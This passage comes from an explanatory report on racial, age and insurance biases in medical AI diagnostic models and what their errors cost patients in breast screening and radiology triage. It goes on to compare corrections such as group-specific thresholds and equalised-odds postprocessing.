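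So the tool showed no fault when the researchers compared its scores with costs, but a large one when they compared them with illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The useful check was to compare a second outcome among patients with the same score. The tool's maker repeated the finding on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* suggests that such a check doesn't need a large sample. Its method compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

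### Unequal testing

A disease usually enters the record only after someone tests for it. If doctors test one group less, its recorded prevalence will be too low and its recorded cases may be mostly severe. An evaluator can compare how often each group gets the test and what share of results are positive. A low testing rate with a high share of positives suggests that doctors test that group only when the signs are obvious. This is only a hint, because the share of positives also depends on how common the disease is.

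*Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2026) compared the health records of 134,513 Americans with the conditions they reported themselves. For 78% of the conditions, the records were less reliable for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. A model that predicted type 2 diabetes was 9.4 points less sensitive for these people. Adding the self-reported conditions to the model raised its sensitivity for them by 11.2 points.

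A model can score better on a group that receives poorer care. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids months later. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, and earlier research had found they had worse access to opioids. Yet the AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients. When the researchers matched each Black patient with one or two similar white patients, the AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89.

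One explanation is that risk varied more among the Black patients. An AUC is higher when a group contains many patients at very high and very low risk, because those patients are easy to rank. Ladhania and colleagues suggest that unequal care before the model existed contributed to this variation, but they had no direct measure of access to care or the quality of the records, and they call their results consistent with such bias, not proof of it. The matching does not fully explain the difference either. It narrowed the gap from about 0.07 to about 0.04, and the gap lost statistical significance partly because the matched sample was smaller.

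The same model had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in Black patients than in white patients, and a higher share of Black patients went on to prolonged use (26% against 20%), which is the pattern of E and F.

Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) report a similarly surprising result in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*. Models of childhood obesity performed better for African American children and for those on Medicaid. They hypothesize that the diagnoses most closely linked to obesity were more common among these children, which gave the models more useful information. A higher AUC in a disadvantaged group therefore does not prove that the group's records are sound.

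### Machines, hospitals and age

Patients from different groups often go to different hospitals, are tested on different machines or arrive at different stages of a disease. Suppose one scanner raises every score by 0.5 and another lowers every score by 0.5. The two scanners then have the error rates of groups A and B. If 80% of one patient group and 20% of another use the first scanner, the model will have a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 26% in the first group, compared with 74% and 12% in the second. Among patients tested on the same scanner, the two groups would have identical error rates.

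Some models rely on details other than signs of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites work in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether an image carried a hip fracture label, and other work in which models relied on chest drains, rulers and the letters that mark left and right. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise the hospital an image came from. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain will tend to miss patients who have not yet been treated. Any group that waits longer for treatment will then have more missed diagnoses, even if their lungs look the same as other patients' lungs.

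A gap that shrinks when the evaluator compares like with like is a sign of this kind of cause. Race gaps in AUC on chest radiographs disappeared within single hospitals, and most of the insurance gaps in false alarms disappeared within age bands. Differences in the stage of disease produce a different pattern of errors. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of places that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages. Early disease is harder to see, so the places that refer early should have more misses without the matching drop in false alarms that a score shift brings.

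Splitting the data by hospital, machine and age can leave few patients in each subgroup. Pfohl and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps every patient in the comparison. The evaluator picks a variable, such as the scanner, and reweights the whole patient population to match one group's mix of scanners. If the reweighted population has the same error rate as that group, the scanner explains the gap. In the example, the two patient groups together have a sensitivity of 81% (assuming equal numbers of sick patients). Reweighting them to an 80:20 mix of scanners gives 88%, the same as the first group's sensitivity.

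Which variable can explain a gap depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues set out four simple cases.

| How the groups differ | Their term | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different characteristics, but the same characteristics mean the same risk | Covariate shift | The characteristics, if the model doesn't use the group |
| Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same | Label shift | Disease status, if the model can't tell the groups apart |
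| The same characteristics mean a different risk | Outcome shift | The predicted risk, if it is as accurate as possible in each group |
| The same prevalence, but the disease looks different | Presentation shift | The predicted risk, on the same condition |

The conditions in the last column are a weakness of the method. A very bad model can pass some of these tests as easily as a good one, because the method can't separate errors that any model would make from errors due to poor training. Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on American census records, using the census data to predict income and public insurance, so its use on medical images is still largely theoretical. They also assume in their table that the data represent the patients the model will serve. When a hospital's records leave out certain patients, the comparison can mislead unless the evaluator knows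 how that selection works.

### Models that recognise the group

A model that isn't given a patient's race can often predict it from the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models could identify race from chest radiographs with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, even among people of similar body-mass index. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. The AUC was 0.81 for models using mammograms and 0.54 for breast density alone.

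How easily a model can recognise a group varies widely. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained networks to predict patients' groups from five image datasets.

| Images | Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Men and women | 0.64 |
| Skin | Men and women | 0.72 |
| Skin | Under 60, and 60 or over | 0.80 |
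| Retina | Under 60, and 60 or over | 0.81 |
| Skin | Lighter and darker skin | 0.89 |
| Chest | Under 60, and 60 or over | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Chest | White and non-white patients | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Chest | Men and women | 0.98 to 0.99 |

They then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. Where the AUC for predicting a patient's group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. On chest radiographs, where the groups are easiest to tell apart, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group but was mostly unharmed for the other. A network that recognises the mislabelled group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it. If it can't recognise the group, it has to use one rule for everybody, which the other group's accurate labels partly correct.

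An audit that compares groups can miss faulty labels when the model can't tell the groups apart. For example, if half the patients belong to a group whose records omit a quarter of the cases, and both groups have the same prevalence, such a model will underestimate everyone's risk by about an eighth. It will miss more disease in both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the omitted cases. Equal error rates on retinal photographs are therefore weaker evidence of sound labels than equal error rates on chest radiographs.

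Models with more demographic information in their internal features also tend to have larger gaps between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston radiographs and tested how well each model's features predicted age, race and sex. For the "no finding" label, how well the features predicted age had a correlation of 0.82 with the gap in missed disease between age groups. The corresponding correlation was 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex with a collapsed lung.

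A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that the models used the information. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) came closer to proof in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained a disease model to predict the patient's age as well, and varied how strongly training rewarded or penalized accurate age predictions. This produced 125 models that encoded different amounts of information about age. If the gap between age groups grows and shrinks with the amount of age information, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

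| Task and trait | Correlation between information and gap | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age: original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, with sick patients made 11 years older on average | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The second and third rows show that the test responds when researchers plant or remove a shortcut. They also show that checking whether a model can predict a patient's age isn't enough to detect the shortcut. Among models that predicted age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 47% per decade of life after training on the skewed data and by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

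Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not seem to explain why the acne model was much less sensitive in older patients. This conclusion is less certain than the others. The correlation for acne is 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, although only the 0.22 meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even when a model has been shown to use a demographic cue, the cue may be worth keeping. The model that recognised groups E and F made fewer errors of both kinds than the one that didn't. Brown and colleagues therefore call the use of a trait a shortcut only if it affects fairness without improving performance much. In detecting an enlarged heart, some of their models carried less information about race, had smaller gaps between groups and performed just as well, so the cue wasn't needed. In detecting fluid around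 the lungs in the original data, suppressing information about age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate.

### An order of checks

The order of the checks matters because they depend on one another. Calibration results mean little until someone has examined the records, and retraining a model is pointless if the gap comes from a scanner.

1. Compare the groups within each hospital, machine and age band, or reweight the patients so that these match. A hospital can do this with data it already has. If the gap disappears, the evaluator should look at the machines or the mix of patients before blaming the model's treatment of the group.
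2. Ask what the label measures and who gets tested. Then have experts re-read a sample from each group, including apparent false alarms and patients whom the model didn't flag. If many recorded labels are wrong, recalculate the error rates before going further.
3. Compare the AUCs. A clearly lower AUC in one group points to poorer images, earlier disease or too little training data, though a more uniform group of patients can have the same effect. Matching patients on their characteristics, as in the opioid study, helps to tell these apart.
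4. Compare prevalence, and the frequency of disease among patients near the cut-off. If prevalence differs but the frequency near the cut-off is the same, the model may be working as it should. If the frequency near the cut-off differs, the scores mean different things in the two groups.
5. Ask the developer for a shortcut test, since it requires retraining the model many times. If the gap follows the demographic information, compare the accuracy of models with and without it.
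6. Have clinicians who know the patients judge which explanation is plausible. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal accounts can fit the same data equally well. A low recorded rate of heart disease in young women, for instance, could mean that they have less of it or that doctors seldom look, and a model that has learned the low rate is right in the first case and dangerous in the second.

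## What each error costs in screening and in triage

When a model over-diagnoses one group and under-diagnoses another, which group it harms more depends on what happens to patients after each error. In screening, a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests for a healthy person, and a miss lets disease grow until the next screening or the first symptom. In triage, every patient eventually sees a doctor, but errors change who has to wait.

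### A false alarm in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best data on how each error affects patients, because programmes have followed hundreds of thousands of women for years. These data describe errors by human readers, but a woman recalled by mistake by software would go through much the same tests.

*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) estimates the chance of at least one false positive over ten years, based on nearly 3 million mammograms of 903,495 American women. The ranges in the table cover ordinary digital mammography and tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional version.

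| At least one false positive in ten years | Screened every year | Screened every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% to 56% | 36% to 38% |
| Advice to return early for another scan, usually after six months | 17% to 18% | about 10% |
| Advice to have a biopsy | 11% to 12% | 7% |

Even without AI, the risk of a false recall differs between groups of women. With yearly tomosynthesis, 61% of women in their forties would have a false recall within ten years, compared with 40% of women in their seventies. Among women in their forties, the figure was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones.

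Recall rates also differ between countries. According to Ho and colleagues, American radiologists recall about 12% of women at each digital mammogram, and 4.4% of those recalled have cancer. That is about 22 false alarms for each cancer found. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) covers 901,133 screening exams in the southern Netherlands, where radiologists recalled 2.3% of women. Of those, 27% had cancer, which is fewer than three false alarms per cancer. The two populations differ in age and in how often women attend, but recall rules probably matter too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that recall rules largely determine how many false positives a programme produces, whatever imaging method it uses.

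Most false recalls end after more imaging. Needle biopsies are generally safe, though they can cause pain and bleeding. Open surgical biopsies carry more risk. About 4% to 6% of patients get an infection, and 2% to 10% develop a haematoma (a pocket of blood under the skin). False-positive mammograms also cost the United States about $2.8 billion a year.

Researchers disagree about how long anxiety lasts after a false positive. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites British evidence of distress for up to three years, especially after more invasive tests, and an American study that found only a brief rise in anxiety. The difference may come from the questionnaires, since the European studies asked specifically about breast screening and the American one asked about anxiety in general. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time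 and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, followed 272 Danish women for three years after doctors ruled out cancer. The effects faded with time, and women who had waited longer for the all-clear did not fare significantly worse. In lung screening, *The half-painted picture* describes a study of 2,812 people in which those with false positives were no more anxious one or six months later than those with negative results.

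A false alarm can also keep women away from later screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) covers 3.5 million American mammograms. After a correct normal result, 77% of women came back within 30 months. The share was 2 percentage points lower after a false positive that led only to more imaging, 10 points lower after advice to have a biopsy and 16 points lower after advice to return early for another scan. Among Asian and Hispanic women, the last of these drops was 20 to 25 points. (Some of the women may have gone to clinics outside the study.)

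Women who stay away from screening after a false positive belong to a group with a higher than average risk of breast cancer. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that in Sweden, 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer over the next 20 years, compared with 7.3% of other women. A false positive can therefore lead to a late diagnosis years afterwards, and a table of error rates would not show the connection.

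More testing also finds more abnormalities. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a study of insured American women in which every 1,000 MRI screens led to about 173 more procedures and 130 more outpatient visits than 1,000 mammograms. A group with many false alarms gets more tests, so it probably also has more overdiagnosis in the epidemiological sense, which its false positive rate does not include.

### A missed cancer

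When a screening reader misses a woman's cancer, she gets a normal result, and the cancer goes undetected until the next screen finds it or she notices a symptom. In a study by Duijm and colleagues, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer and judged that the original readers should have recalled 1,337 of them, or about 1.5 per 1,000 screening exams.

| | Found without delay | Missed, then found at the next screen | Missed, then found between screens |
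|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,427 | 992 | 345 |
| Invasive tumours over 20 mm | 19% | 23% | 59% |
| Invasive tumours that had spread to lymph nodes | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| Breast removed | 17% | 19% | 43% |
| Alive after five years | 93.9% | 93.8% | 86.9% |

About three quarters of the missed cancers were found at the next screen, and these women survived as often as women without a delay. This doesn't prove the delay was harmless, because a cancer that causes no symptoms for two years probably grows slowly. This group therefore contains the misses least likely to do damage.

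Cancers that appear between screens, called interval cancers, tend to grow faster. The fairest comparison for the 345 women with missed cancers is therefore with women whose interval cancers had not been detectable at the last screen. Five-year survival was practically the same, at 87% and 88%. But the women with missed cancers had larger tumours, and 43% of them had a mastectomy, compared with 30% of the others. The clearest harm from a miss in this programme was therefore harsher treatment. A difference in deaths might appear only in a larger group or with longer follow-up.

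Outcomes look worse in older data. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* reports on women in Wales screened between 1998 and 2001. After ten years, 55% of women with missed interval cancers were alive, compared with 78% of those whose interval cancers were not visible at screening and 82% of those with cancers found by screening. The missed group had only about 120 women, and treatment has improved since then.

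*Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials* cites studies in which women with interval cancers were two to three times as likely to die of breast cancer as women with screen-detected cancers. But reading errors account for only a minority of interval cancers. The Dutch reviewers judged that 24% were misses, and a re-reading cited in *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* put the share at about 35%. Most of the extra deaths may therefore come from fast-growing cancers that no reader could have caught.

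### Longer waits after an abnormal result

A correct flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and some groups wait longer for follow-up than others. Across 109 American imaging centres between 2009 and 2019, the median time from an abnormal screening mammogram to a biopsy was 21 days for white women, 27 for Hispanic women, 29 for Black women and 30 for Asian women. After 90 days, 14.1% of Black women and 11.5% of white women had not had the biopsy their radiologist recommended. The centre a woman attended explained more of this gap than her age, medical history or neighbourhood.

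An older and much smaller study in six American cities, *Time to definitive diagnosis of breast cancer*, found a wider gap. It took 60 days for half of the Latina women to get a definite diagnosis, compared with 27 days for half of the non-Hispanic white women. In Denmark, waits for follow-up differ between regions, even after researchers account for income and education. Overall, 14.2% of women there waited more than 30 days, according to *Socioeconomic variation in adherence to follow-up after an abnormal screening mammogram*.

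Waiting several months for a colonoscopy after a positive stool test can be dangerous. *Rates and Timing of Follow-up Colonoscopy After a Positive Stool-Based Test* cites studies in which people who waited a long time, especially more than six months, had more bowel cancer and more deaths from it. People who wait longest may also be sicker or poorer to begin with, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

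Equal error rates can harm one group more than another. If one group waits twice as long for a biopsy, its healthy patients spend twice as long fearing cancer after a false alarm, and its sick patients benefit less from being correctly flagged. An evaluator who has only the model's outputs can't see either effect.

### How the two errors add up in a queue

A false alarm in screening mostly harms the person who receives it, but in triage it also harms the people behind that person in the queue. Software that moves suspicious scans to the front is now common in radiology, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 such products.

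Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for the average wait. For one radiologist who finishes the scan in hand before turning to the next, and who takes equally long on average over every kind of scan, they reduce to

wait if flagged = R ÷ (1 − f)

wait if not flagged = R ÷ [(1 − f) × (1 − u)]

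Here u is the share of time the radiologist is busy, f is the share of time spent on flagged scans, and R is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one.

Suppose groups A and B share a queue, scans arrive at random, and each takes ten minutes to read on average. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and reading times are exponentially distributed, the average wait for the scan already being read to finish, R, is 8 minutes. The model flags 25% of all patients, so the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans, f, is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. A flagged patient then waits an average of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 minutes, and an unflagged patient waits 8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) = 50 minutes.

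| Average wait in minutes | Radiologist busy 80% of the time | Radiologist busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No model, first come first served | 40 | 190 |
| Flagged | 10 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 249 |
| Not flagged, if A had B's false positive rate | 45 | 219 |

A sick patient whom the model misses waits 50 minutes, 10 minutes longer than without a model. A's extra false alarms account for about half of that delay. In the busier department, they add 30 minutes.

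Most of the missed patients are in group B and most of the false alarms are in group A, so both errors make B wait longer relative to A. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, sick patients wait an average of 13 minutes in A and 22 in B, while healthy patients wait 38 minutes in A and 47 in B. The model changes only the order of the queue, so the overall average wait is 40 minutes with or without it, and any time saved for A's healthy patients is added to other patients' waits.

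Mastrianni and colleagues also found that prioritizing one disease can delay the diagnosis of another. They simulated a single radiologist reading brain scans with software that detects strokes caused by a blocked large artery, but no software to detect bleeding around the brain. At a false positive rate of about 20%, the software saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery and delayed those with bleeding by less than 15 minutes. At higher false positive rates, the saving shrank and the delay grew to about 50 minutes. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) simulated a queue of chest radiographs and found that patients the software missed waited much longer for their reports than they would have without it. Limiting how long any scan could wait greatly reduced these delays.

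These effects depend on how long the queue is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. The same calculation implies that a miss delays a patient most in those departments.

Data from a real hospital are consistent with this. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the time to a first report before and after a Chicago hospital installed software to detect blood clots in the lungs. For patients with a clot, the average fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. At night and on weekends, when fewer scans arrived, the average fell from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's model suggests that one more radiologist during working hours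 would have reduced the time saved to almost nothing.

Neither the simulations nor the Chicago study measured whether patients recovered or died. The evidence on bowel cancer concerns delays of months, so it can't show how an extra 10 or 30 minutes affects someone with a clot or a stroke.

### Weighing the errors with net benefit

To compare a group that has more misses with a group that has more false alarms, an evaluator has to put both errors on one scale. Net benefit does this with an exchange rate, r, the number of false alarms that together are as bad as one miss.

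net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ r) ÷ number of patients

For group A at a rate of 9, this is (933 − 2,777 ÷ 9) ÷ 10,000, or 0.062. The model is as useful for group A as a test that finds 62 sick patients in every 1,000 people and raises no false alarms. The highest possible value here is 0.100, because 10% of patients are sick.

| One miss is as bad as | Group A | Group B | Flagging everyone in either group |
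|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false alarms | 0.001 | 0.049 | −0.200 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 40 false alarms | 0.086 | 0.068 | 0.078 |

The model does equally well for the two groups if one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, because it finds 242 more sick patients in A than in B but raises 2,176 more false alarms there, or about nine for each extra patient found. It does worse for B if a miss counts for more than that, and worse for A if it counts for less.

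The last column shows that at a rate of 40, B's patients would do better if the hospital dropped the model and sent everyone for the follow-up test. At a rate of 3, the model gives A's patients almost no benefit over testing nobody.

The harm does lower net benefit across all patients. At an exchange rate of 9, it is 0.062, compared with 0.068 for the same model without the score shift, and it is also lower at rates of 3 and 40. But this overall figure can't show which group is harmed. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC don't include an exchange rate, so a report that gives only those figures leaves the value judgement to the reader, usually without saying so.

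Informed people disagree about the rate. The clinicians' cut-offs for ovarian tumours implied rates from 1.5 to 19. If A and B were groups of their patients, some clinicians would therefore say the model fails A, and others would say it fails B.

In screening trials, adding a second type of scan to mammograms caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. According to figures that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected, adding ultrasound in a Japanese trial caused about 18 false recalls for each extra cancer found. For women with extremely dense breasts, adding MRI caused about 32 false positives for each interval cancer prevented. European breast imaging specialists recommend offering MRI to these women. A Canadian task force advised against extra scans for women with dense breasts at moderate risk, though it considered the evidence very uncertain.

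Net benefit is harder to compare between groups when prevalence differs, because a group with more disease has more to gain from any decent model. The predicted risks for groups E and F were all correct, but with the hospital's weighting, which counts one miss as much as four false alarms, net benefit is 0.054 for E and 0.229 for F. This gap comes from F's higher prevalence and is not evidence that the model treats E unfairly.

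### Is a missed diagnosis the worse error?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call under-diagnosis "potentially worse than misdiagnosis" because a misdiagnosed patient still receives care, and the clinician can use other symptoms and tests to correct the mistake.

This argument is strong for triage, its intended use. When software wrongly moves a healthy patient's radiograph to the front, the radiologist clears the patient after a reading that would have taken place anyway. In the example, a sick patient whom the software misses waits 50 minutes instead of 10. If anything, the argument is too mild for triage, because it covers only the misdiagnosed patient and not the sick people whom a false alarm delays.

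The case for tolerating false positives is weaker when only an invasive test can correct them. A woman at a screening clinic usually has no symptoms for a doctor to check, so ruling out cancer may take a biopsy. With an ovarian tumour, doctors may discover the error only after an advanced operation that the woman didn't need. With overdiagnosis in the epidemiological sense, no later test can reveal the mistake.

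Even in these settings, one miss may well be worse than one false alarm, as all of the clinicians' exchange rates for ovarian tumours imply. But the group with more misses isn't necessarily worse off, because the number of errors matters too. Suppose A and B kept their error rates but had a prevalence of 0.5%, roughly as in cancer screening. Among 10,000 patients in each group, the model would find about 12 more cancers in A than in B and raise about 2,400 more false alarms. The two groups would be equally badly off if one miss were as bad as about 200 false alarms. At the screening trials' exchange rates of 18 and 32, A would be worse off, but at a prevalence of 10%, B would be worse off at those same exchange rates.

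Net benefit also assumes that an error of one kind does the same harm in every group. The return figures are some evidence against this, since a false alarm seems to deter Asian and Hispanic women from further screening more than it deters other women. An evaluator could give each group its own exchange rate, but would need data to justify the difference, and few studies measure the consequences of errors by group.

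In triage, net benefit can identify the wrong group as worse off. It counts A's false alarms as a harm to A, although the falsely flagged patients are seen sooner and other patients wait longer as a result. At a rate of 3, A appears worse off, yet both sick and healthy patients in A wait less than their counterparts in B.

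## Correcting the gap and what the correction costs

The simplest correction for groups A and B is to give each its own threshold. A's scores are 0.5 too high and B's are 0.5 too low, so the hospital raises A's threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 and lowers B's to 0.5. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, as if the scores had never shifted. Total false alarms fall from about 3,378 to 2,856 and total misses from 376 to 317, but misses in A rise from 67 to 159.

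### Are the extra misses acceptable?

The hospital has other options, because it can move either threshold without touching the other.

| Thresholds | Missed in A | Missed in B | False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.0, B 1.0 (shared) | 67 | 309 | 2,777 | 601 | 5,002 |
| A 1.5, B 0.5 | 159 | 159 | 1,428 | 1,428 | 4,538 |
| A 1.0, B 0.5 | 67 | 159 | 2,777 | 1,428 | 5,979 |
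| A 1.0, B 0.0 | 67 | 67 | 2,777 | 2,777 | 7,420 |

Moving both thresholds leads to more missed cases in A, but for each extra miss, about 15 healthy people there avoid a false alarm. In B, it adds five or six false alarms for each extra case found. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, for example, both groups are better off than before.

The argument against changing A's threshold is that the new one misses 92 sick people in A whom the old one would have caught, and missing them helps no one in B. All of B's gain comes from lowering B's own threshold, which a hospital could do without changing A's, as in the third row.

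The option in the third row requires almost 1,000 more follow-up tests than the shared threshold, which a clinic with room for only 5,000 can't provide. If there is room, the choice depends on the exchange rate, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed case. Above about 15, raising A's threshold makes A worse off, and some of the clinicians' rates for ovarian tumours were that high. Below about 5.5, B is worse off, because its new false alarms outweigh the extra cases found.

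The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that equality may not be worth having if it can be reached only by making people worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that enforcing equality between groups can make the results worse for all of them, and criticises the standard fairness measures for ignoring this. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which isn't about medicine, finds that putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on closing the gap can lower the better-off group's rate. This result applies only loosely to medicine, because being flagged is less clearly a benefit than being accepted for a loan.

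### Equalising both error rates

The standard method comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It adjusts the output of a finished model, without retraining it, to meet a condition called equalised odds. Under this condition, sick patients have the same chance of being flagged in every group, and the chance for healthy patients is also the same across groups.

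1. For each group, plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This is the group's ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC.
2. Find the combinations of the two rates that lie on or below every group's curve, since no group can do better than its own curve.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest total cost, given how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.
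4. Give each group the threshold that produces those rates.

The last step is easy with a pure score shift, because A and B have the same curve and a given point on it just corresponds to a different threshold in each group. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and show that fixed thresholds can then equalise both rates exactly.

The scores rank patients better in group D than in group C, so D's curve lies above C's everywhere except at the two ends, where the model flags everybody or nobody. No pair of useful thresholds gives both groups the same two rates. The method can't raise C to D's curve, so it lowers D to C's by deciding some of D's cases at random.

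Suppose C stays at a sensitivity of 0.691 and a false positive rate of 0.309. To give D the same rates, the hospital would flag everyone in D who scores above 2.27, flag no one who scores below −0.27, and flip a coin for the remaining 59% of D's patients. If D has 1,000 sick and 9,000 healthy patients, its misses would rise from 159 to 309 and its false alarms from 1,428 to 2,777, while C's results would not change. This is levelling down, and a hospital ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve it.

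Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the worst-served group limiting the result for everyone. A decision-maker who has to meet the condition is worse off when predictions about any group are poor, and so has a reason to collect better data on that group. That makes sense for a bank, which loses money on bad lending decisions. The argument is much weaker for a hospital, because D's patients would bear most of the harm.

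They also offer a milder condition that equalises only sensitivity and never requires a coin toss. C's threshold would have to drop to 0.5 to match D's sensitivity of 0.841, and the model would then flag half of C's healthy patients. D would be unaffected, but C would have more false alarms because the model ranks C's patients poorly.

Minimum standards also avoid levelling down. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) includes a version of this for choosing patients' care, in which each group gets the threshold with the widest coverage that keeps its rate of harm under a cap. For a diagnostic model, a hospital could use the limits from the earlier test, a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a false positive rate of at most 0.20. Any threshold from 1.34 to 1.66 meets both limits in group A, and any from 0.34 to 0.66 meets them in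 group B. No threshold meets both in group C, because holding the false positive rate to 0.20 leaves a sensitivity of only 0.56. The hospital then knows that group C needs a better model, and it has no reason to make group D's results worse.

Neither approach can show that a gap should be corrected. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which the scores, groups and outcomes have the same statistics. In one, the best score relies on group membership, and in the other it relies on a directly relevant trait such as wealth. No test based on those statistics can tell the two situations apart. If the gap comes only from a difference in prevalence, as it did for E and F, equalising the error rates makes the decisions worse.

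### Problems with group thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for every combination of two sexes, four age bands and four race groups would mean 32 thresholds. Detecting B's extra misses requires 120 sick patients, and having that many in each combination would require 3,840 in total. Because real patients are never spread evenly across the combinations, a hospital would need more than that.

Thresholds are also unreliable when they are set using few patients. Suppose a hospital has 20 sick patients from a group and sets the threshold so that the model catches 80% of them. The true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from about 62% to 94%. The threshold would typically be off by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than the shift between Black and white patients' scores for pleural effusion in Boston, which was 0.2 standard deviations. Correcting a shift of that size with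 so few patients would leave the threshold further off than before about half the time. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming the statistics are known precisely.

They also assume that the hospital knows each patient's group, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out. If a sick patient from B is recorded as belonging to A, the model applies the threshold of 1.5 to scores that are already too low and misses the disease half the time, compared with 31% under the shared threshold. Group B as a whole would still benefit as long as fewer than about 44% of its patients were misrecorded, but the misrecorded patients would be worse off than with no correction.

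Race is especially awkward to record. For the Boston patients, Lotfinia and colleagues used the race recorded most often across each patient's admissions. Their race comparisons left out patients whose race was missing or recorded as "other", but a clinic still has to choose a threshold for those patients.

Race is also a crude substitute for whatever shifted the scores. In the earlier example, one scanner adds 0.5 to every score, the other subtracts 0.5, and 80% of one patient group is tested on the first. The group's average shift is 0.3, so a group threshold would be about 1.3. A sick member of the group tested on the other scanner would then be missed 42% of the time instead of 31%. A separate threshold for each scanner would be right for every patient and wouldn't require knowing their race.

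### Correcting by image type or by predicted risk

Lotter's correction for chest radiographs sets one threshold for images in which the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back and another for images in which they pass from back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the mix of views can differ between groups. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, the separate thresholds reduced the gap in under-diagnosis between racial groups.

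View probably explains only part of the gap. In Lotfinia and colleagues' models, the race gap in false alarms was significant in 114 of 117 when they compared patients within the same hospital, and in 102 when they compared patients within the same hospital and view. Setting a separate threshold for each view can't remove a difference between patients who had the same view.

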